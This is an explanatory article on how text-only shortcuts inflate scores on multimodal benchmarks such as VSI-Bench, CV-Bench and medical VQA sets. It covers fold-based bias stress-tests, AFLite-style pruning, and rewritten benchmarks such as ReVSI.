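A model that answers correctly without the image may just be good at medicine. A doctor who reads about a lifelong smoker coughing up blood will suspect lung cancer before looking at the X-ray, and medical exams are meant to test such judgement. Wang and colleagues accept this and stress that the same clue can be legitimate in one question and a shortcut in another. For example, a chest tube in an X-ray may be what the question asks about, or it may reveal the patient's treatment.

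Expertise can't explain the ReXVQA result, where a small language model beat radiologists who had the X-rays. Expertise is a more plausible explanation for the six medical datasets, where most of the blind score came from the question text. But a model may use that text by applying medical knowledge, remembering a published question or recognising patterns specific to the dataset, and the experiments don't separate these. The researchers also removed or neutralised patient details such as ethnicity, occupation and travel in 302 questions that didn't need them. Average accuracy in each of four model families changed by less than 1.3 points, so the models did not depend much on these details.

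Whether expertise excuses a high blind score also depends on what the full score is used to claim. If a hospital wants to know how often a system reaches the right diagnosis from a full case, the text is part of the case and the blind score doesn't need to be subtracted. If a company uses the same score as evidence that its model can read X-rays, the blind score matters a great deal. But subtracting it underestimates how often the model reads the image correctly, because the model may have done so even on questions it could have guessed from the text. Wang and colleagues recommend publishing the full score alongside the scores with each part of the input removed. Expertise does not justify a mirage, because a doctor without the X-ray may make an educated guess but would not describe what the X-ray shows.

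The missing comparison is how well doctors answer the questions without the images. The VQA paper reports a similar test on ordinary questions, in which a network trained on the questions beat people who couldn't see the photographs. If doctors scored as high as the models on a medical benchmark without seeing the images, knowledge alone could explain the models' blind answers. If the models scored higher, the difference would more likely come from memorised questions or clues in the wording.

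## Template questions: training a text-only model on the test set

The small language model that beat radiologists on chest X-ray questions had learned from 100,000 public training questions. But many benchmarks publish only a test set. Some of these use a program to write the questions by filling fixed templates with details from labelled images or videos. Even if each question is clear and correct, the answers as a whole can follow a pattern that a model can learn.

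*Thinking in Space* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) introduced VSI-Bench, a test of spatial understanding with 5,130 questions about 288 videos of indoor spaces. Other researchers had already scanned the rooms in 3D, so a program could calculate how many chairs a room contains or how far the sofa is from the television. The program generated seven of the eight types of question, and people wrote the eighth, which asks for routes. Reviewers answered the questions without seeing the official answers and flagged any that seemed wrong or ambiguous.

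*Cambrian-1* (2024) introduced CV-Bench, which has 2,638 multiple-choice questions about photographs, such as how many objects there are or which of two objects is closer to the camera. A program generated these questions too, and the researchers inspected each one and removed any that were unclear.

### Patterns across the answers

The answer to 53% of VSI-Bench's counting questions is "2", according to *ReVSI* (2026), which rebuilt the benchmark. Yang and colleagues had left out objects that appear only once, a rule that avoids trivial questions. But most rooms contain only a few objects of any one kind, so the rule made "2" the most common answer.

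Always answering "2" scores 62%, because VSI-Bench gives partial credit for numerical answers. Its metric, mean relative accuracy, checks whether an answer is off by less than 50%, then by less than 45%, and so on down to 5%. The score is the share of these ten checks that the answer passes. When there are three objects, the answer "2" is off by a third, so it passes four checks and scores 0.4. For the total to reach 62%, about 23% of the correct answers must be "3".

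Size questions have a similar problem. Dishwashers in VSI-Bench average 90 cm along their longest side, with a standard deviation of only 3.4 cm, so a model can answer without the video. Ceiling lights average 72 cm with a standard deviation of 56 cm, so their sizes are much harder to guess.

Brown and colleagues found that in CV-Bench, a book is the closer object in 60 of the 64 depth questions that involve one. The program labels an object as closer only if its farthest corner is nearer to the camera than the other object's nearest corner. Small objects like books meet this condition easily, and people probably label books mainly when they are close enough to see clearly.

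Yang and colleagues tried to rule out shortcuts by spreading the right answers evenly over the option letters and running a blind test, without the video, on six of the strongest models. The models generally scored below 34.0%, the score from always giving each task's most common answer, and GPT-4o scored 14.5%. Yang and colleagues concluded that the video is essential. But a model that has never seen VSI-Bench can't use information about which answers are common in it, so the blind test did not measure what a model could learn from the answers.

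Brown and colleagues generated 10,000 more questions from the same kinds of template as VSI-Bench, using other rooms, and trained LLaVA-Video-7B on them. Its score on VSI-Bench rose from 36.7% to 57.1% with the video and from 25.9% to 44.7% without it. Because the model gained 19 points without the video, the 20-point gain with it is weak evidence of better spatial understanding.

*ReVSI* provides more direct evidence that some models rely on such habits. It asked models to count objects in a completely black video, where the right answer is zero. Qwen3-VL-8B, a general model, was right 99.8% of the time, but Cambrian-S-7B, a model trained for spatial questions, was never right. When asked for the size of an object, InternVL3.5-8B scored 65.0% with the real videos and 50.3% with black ones.

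### Five folds

The extra questions could reveal only patterns that they share with the test set. Brown and colleagues' Test-set Stress-Test looks for patterns in the test set itself:

1. Split the test questions at random into five groups, called folds.
2. Train a language model on the questions and answers in four folds, without any images.
3. Score the model on the fifth fold, which it has not seen.
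4. Start again from the untrained model with a different fold held out, until every fold has had its turn.

Every question therefore gets a score from a model that did not train on it. For a multiple-choice question, this bias score, *s(x)*, is the probability that the model gives to the right option. For a numerical question, it is the mean relative accuracy of the model's answer. The benchmark score *S* is the average bias score. The researchers also score the untrained model on each question, written *s*₀*(x)*, and the gain Δ is the average improvement over it:

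$$S=\frac1N\sum_x s(x),\qquad \Delta=\frac1N\sum_x\bigl(s(x)-s_0(x)\bigr)$$

Suppose that a test has only five questions, each with two options, so each fold contains one question. The scores below are invented.

| Question | Right answer | Untrained | Trained on the other four | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the book or the lamp closer? | Book | 0.50 | 0.80 | +0.30 |
| Is the book or the sofa closer? | Book | 0.50 | 0.80 | +0.30 |
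| Is the book or the chair closer? | Book | 0.50 | 0.80 | +0.30 |
| Is the book or the door closer? | Door | 0.50 | 0.10 | −0.40 |
| Is the capital of Nebraska Lincoln or Omaha? | Lincoln | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 |
| Average | | 0.59 | 0.69 | +0.10 |

The benchmark score is 0.69 and the gain is 0.10. The gain comes from the model learning that the book is usually closer, which helps on three questions and hurts on the fourth. The last question has the highest bias score but adds nothing to the gain, because the model could already answer it.

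Scoring by probability is cautious. A system that always chose the book would get three of the four book questions right, or 75%, but the trained model's average probability score on them is only 0.625.

*Beyond 3D VQAs* (2026) describes a quicker way to exploit VSI-Bench. The researchers averaged the object and room sizes in its answers and gave the averages to LLaVA-NeXT-Video-7B as text, which raised its score on distance questions from 0.14 to 0.61. These averages came from the test answers themselves, whereas the folds keep each question's answer from the model that has to predict it.

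### Why MMMU shows no gain

Brown and colleagues used Qwen2-7B as the text-only model and measured a gain of 17.9 points on VSI-Bench, from about 25% to about 43%. The model gained 13.1 points on CV-Bench and lost 0.7 points on MMMU.

The CV-Bench figure is the least certain. Before training, the model often began its reply with a word instead of an option letter, and the researchers gave such replies the credit expected from guessing. Counting them as wrong would have raised the gain to 18.4 points, but some of that would have come from the model learning the answer format. Repeating the experiment gave gains of about 13 to 18 points.

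GPT-4o answers 52.3% of MMMU's multiple-choice questions without their images, so the small gain from training doesn't show that the questions need them. The model answers largely from knowledge it had before the test. Training on four folds teaches it little about the fifth, because learning why the Grange appealed to farmers doesn't help with a question about viruses. The gain excludes whatever the model could do before training, so a benchmark also needs an ordinary blind test.

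Brown and colleagues also built a simpler version of the test to identify the patterns. It uses a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees, and features that researchers choose for each type of question. On VSI-Bench's size questions, the forest scored 61.4%, compared with 29.9% for always giving the most common answer. It relied almost entirely on the typical size of each kind of object.

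Choosing features by hand makes it easy to leak the answer by accident. For example, a feature that records how often the correct object wins in training would reveal which object is correct. The researchers excluded such features and suggest shuffling the answers in the held-out fold to check that no feature's value changes.

### AFLite and iterative pruning

A bias score for each question also suggests which ones to remove. Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues (2019), in *WinoGrande*, had used a similar idea to remove easy items from a large set of sentences in the style of the Winograd Schema Challenge. Their algorithm, AFLite, works in four steps:

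1. Train a language model on a small part of the data, discard that part, and use the model to turn each remaining question into a list of numbers.
2. Train 64 simple classifiers on these lists, each on a different random sample of 10,000 questions, and have each classifier answer the questions outside its sample.
3. Remove up to 500 of the questions that the classifiers answer most reliably, provided that at least 75% of the answers were right.
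4. Repeat until fewer than 500 questions qualify.

Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases*, tested whether AFLite's repeated filtering matters. RoBERTa, a language model, scored 92.6% on SNLI before filtering and 62.6% after AFLite had filtered the data. It scored 72.1% when the researchers instead removed the same number of examples in a single pass with one model. Removing some questions changes which patterns are left. For example, if a program deletes enough counting questions with the answer "2", "3" becomes the best guess.

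Human accuracy also fell, from 88.1% to 77.8%, so AFLite had removed examples that were simply easy as well as examples with a cue. Its classifiers used both the premise and the hypothesis, so they could not distinguish the two kinds of example. Brown and colleagues' procedure, Iterative Bias Pruning, avoids much of this problem because its model is not given the image. Questions that are easy only for someone who can see the photograph therefore stay in. The procedure scores the questions, removes a batch with the highest scores, rescores the rest and repeats until it has removed a set number.

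### VSI-Bench-Debiased

To make VSI-Bench-Debiased, the version of VSI-Bench they released, Brown and colleagues wrote a separate filter for each question type and decided by hand how many questions to remove. They removed 2,768 of the 5,130 questions, or 54%. The next table shows how three models scored before and after the removal. The gap is the difference between the scores with and without the video, which they calculated before rounding.

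| Model | Questions | With video | Without video | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Video-7B, trained on the 10,000 questions | All | 57.1 | 44.7 | 12.4 |
| | Debiased | 48.7 | 32.0 | 16.7 |
| Cambrian-S | All | 66.1 | 46.9 | 19.2 |
| | Debiased | 58.3 | 32.3 | 26.0 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | All | 35.9 | 27.0 | 9.0 |
| | Debiased | 29.6 | 21.2 | 8.5 |

The gap grew most for the two models that had scored highest without the video, and hardly changed for those that had scored low without it. One would expect this if the filters had removed patterns the first two models had learned.

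Removing the same share of questions at random left the gap for the trained LLaVA-Video at 12.4 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.6 over ten attempts, so shrinking the benchmark does not widen the gap by itself. The gap also stayed at 12.4 when random removal took as many questions of each type as the released version did, so the new mix of question types doesn't explain the wider gap either.

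Automatic pruning worked less well. Ranking all the multiple-choice questions together and all the numerical ones together, then removing 1,000 in total, lowered the average bias score but left the gap at 12.4. Ranking each type of question separately and removing 54% overall widened the gap to between 14.1 and 14.7. So a lower bias score doesn't guarantee that the video matters more. On MMMU, where the text-only model had learned nothing from training, removing the 100 highest-ranked of 900 questions had about the same effect as removing 100 at random.

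Removing questions that are easy to guess lowers the blind score almost by definition, so the fall should be interpreted with some caution. The filters may also have created new patterns, such as a different number becoming the most common answer. Brown and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but did not rerun the Stress-Test on the remaining questions, although that would be a quick way to check.

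### Limits of the method

The hand-written filters removed only 2.3% of the easy questions about relative direction, which have two possible answers, but 85.7% of the medium ones. Only 54 medium questions remain, so a score near 50% on them has a margin of error of about 13 points. Weighting tasks equally, as *ReTAC* (2026) does in its evaluation, can reduce the effect of the changed mix, but it cannot make up for having so few medium questions.

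The questions that look biased also depend on the model used to find them. The language model picked 200 questions for removal and the random forest picked 1,000, with 68 in common. Two random selections of those sizes would share about 39. When the researchers replaced Qwen2-7B with LLaMA-3-8B, about 60% of the 1,000 highest-ranked questions stayed the same. They conclude that there is no single correct pruned set.

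Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, had found similar problems with AFLite. They filtered four language tests with each of 18 models. The models' ranking depended on which one did the filtering, and a model did especially badly if it shared its origin with the filtering model. Filtering also kept a disproportionate number of examples on which human annotators disagreed, since a model cannot reliably predict a doubtful label.

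Random folds can split up questions about the same room, so a model may learn something about a room from one question and use it on another. When Brown and colleagues put all the questions about a room in the same fold, the random forest's score on VSI-Bench fell from 43.0% to 38.8%, with most of the drop coming from questions about the order in which objects appear. The language model's gain fell only from 17.9 to 17.0 points. Brown and colleagues recommend reporting results for both kinds of fold.

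Grouping would matter even more for benchmarks that repeat their sentences. If an NLVR2 sentence is true of two image pairs and false of two others, holding out one true copy leaves one true and two false copies in the training data. A model that memorised those copies would answer False and be wrong, so random folds could push its score below chance even though the sentences contain no cue.

Like any text-only baseline, the Stress-Test cannot detect shortcuts that involve the image, as Brown and colleagues acknowledge.

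Researchers can run the same kind of test on the images alone. *From Knowing to Abstaining* (2026) does this for benchmarks that check whether a model recognises unanswerable questions, keeping all questions about an image in one fold. In one older benchmark, the wording alone separated answerable from unanswerable questions perfectly, because the makers had created the unanswerable ones by using standard phrases or removing options. In another, the images alone did so because masking parts of them had left visible traces.

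### Deleting questions or rewriting them

Deleting questions takes little work, but it shrinks the test, can break up its design, and cannot correct wrong answers. WinoGrande's sentences came in pairs that differed by a word or two and had opposite answers, much like balanced pairs. AFLite often removed one sentence and left the other, so about a third of the remaining questions had no partner.

*ReVSI* instead relabelled the objects in 381 scenes, using the videos as well as the 3D scans, and generated new questions. It brought back some objects that appear only once, added questions that count two kinds of object together, and dropped objects with nearly fixed sizes, such as toilets and beds. The table shows the score on each benchmark for always giving the most common answer.

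| Task | VSI-Bench | ReVSI |
|---|---|---|
| Counting | 62.1 | 52.2 |
| Absolute distance | 32.0 | 40.1 |
| Object size | 29.9 | 17.4 |
| Room size | 33.1 | 20.9 |
| Relative distance | 25.1 | 25.8 |
| Relative direction | 47.9 | 31.9 |
| Route planning | 28.4 | 30.2 |

Rewriting helped on four tasks, but a baseline that always gives the same distance now scores higher than before. The researchers had replaced many short distances with longer ones, and an error of half a metre lowers the score much less on a long distance than on a short one. This baseline also misses patterns tied to particular objects, which a text-only model trained on ReVSI could find.

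The corrected answers changed how the models compared. Qwen3-VL-32B scored 61.8% on VSI-Bench and Gemini 3 Pro 60.5%. On ReVSI, Qwen fell to 53.3% and Gemini scored 60.9%. Counting contributed most to Qwen's fall. Its counting score dropped from 74.0% to 46.9%, while Gemini's rose from 45.3% to 60.1%. Some of VSI-Bench's official counts were wrong because the 3D scans had missed objects visible in the video, so a model could lose points by counting correctly. VSI-Bench-Debiased is a subset of the same questions, so it probably still contains some of these errors.

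Rewriting questions takes more work than deleting them. The *ReVSI* researchers did the labelling themselves and say their method is hard to extend to much larger datasets because it needs experts. *ReSTI* (2026) combines the two approaches for STI-Bench, another test of spatial understanding from video. It traced each of the 2,064 questions back to the original data, corrected what it could and removed only the 282 it could not support, leaving 1,782. Repairing questions before deleting any keeps more of the test, although *ReSTI* set out to correct wrong answers rather than remove patterns.

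Researchers now use both replacements for VSI-Bench. *From Reasoning Failures to Composable Video Spatial Intelligence* (2026) uses ReVSI as its main large test. *Ouroboros-Spatial* (2026) reports that its two models score 62.7% and 63.3% on VSI-Bench and about six points lower on the debiased version, and treats the small drop as a sign of real spatial understanding. A drop is hard to interpret unless the same models are also tested without the video. Cambrian-S fell by only eight points and still scored 32.3% blind.

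*SpatialDuet* (2026) instead uses the debiased questions to compare two systems. Its lead over a 3-billion-parameter version of Cambrian-S was 6.9 points on the full test and about as large on the debiased questions. This is better evidence that the lead does not come from the patterns Brown and colleagues removed, though it could still come from patterns their filters missed.
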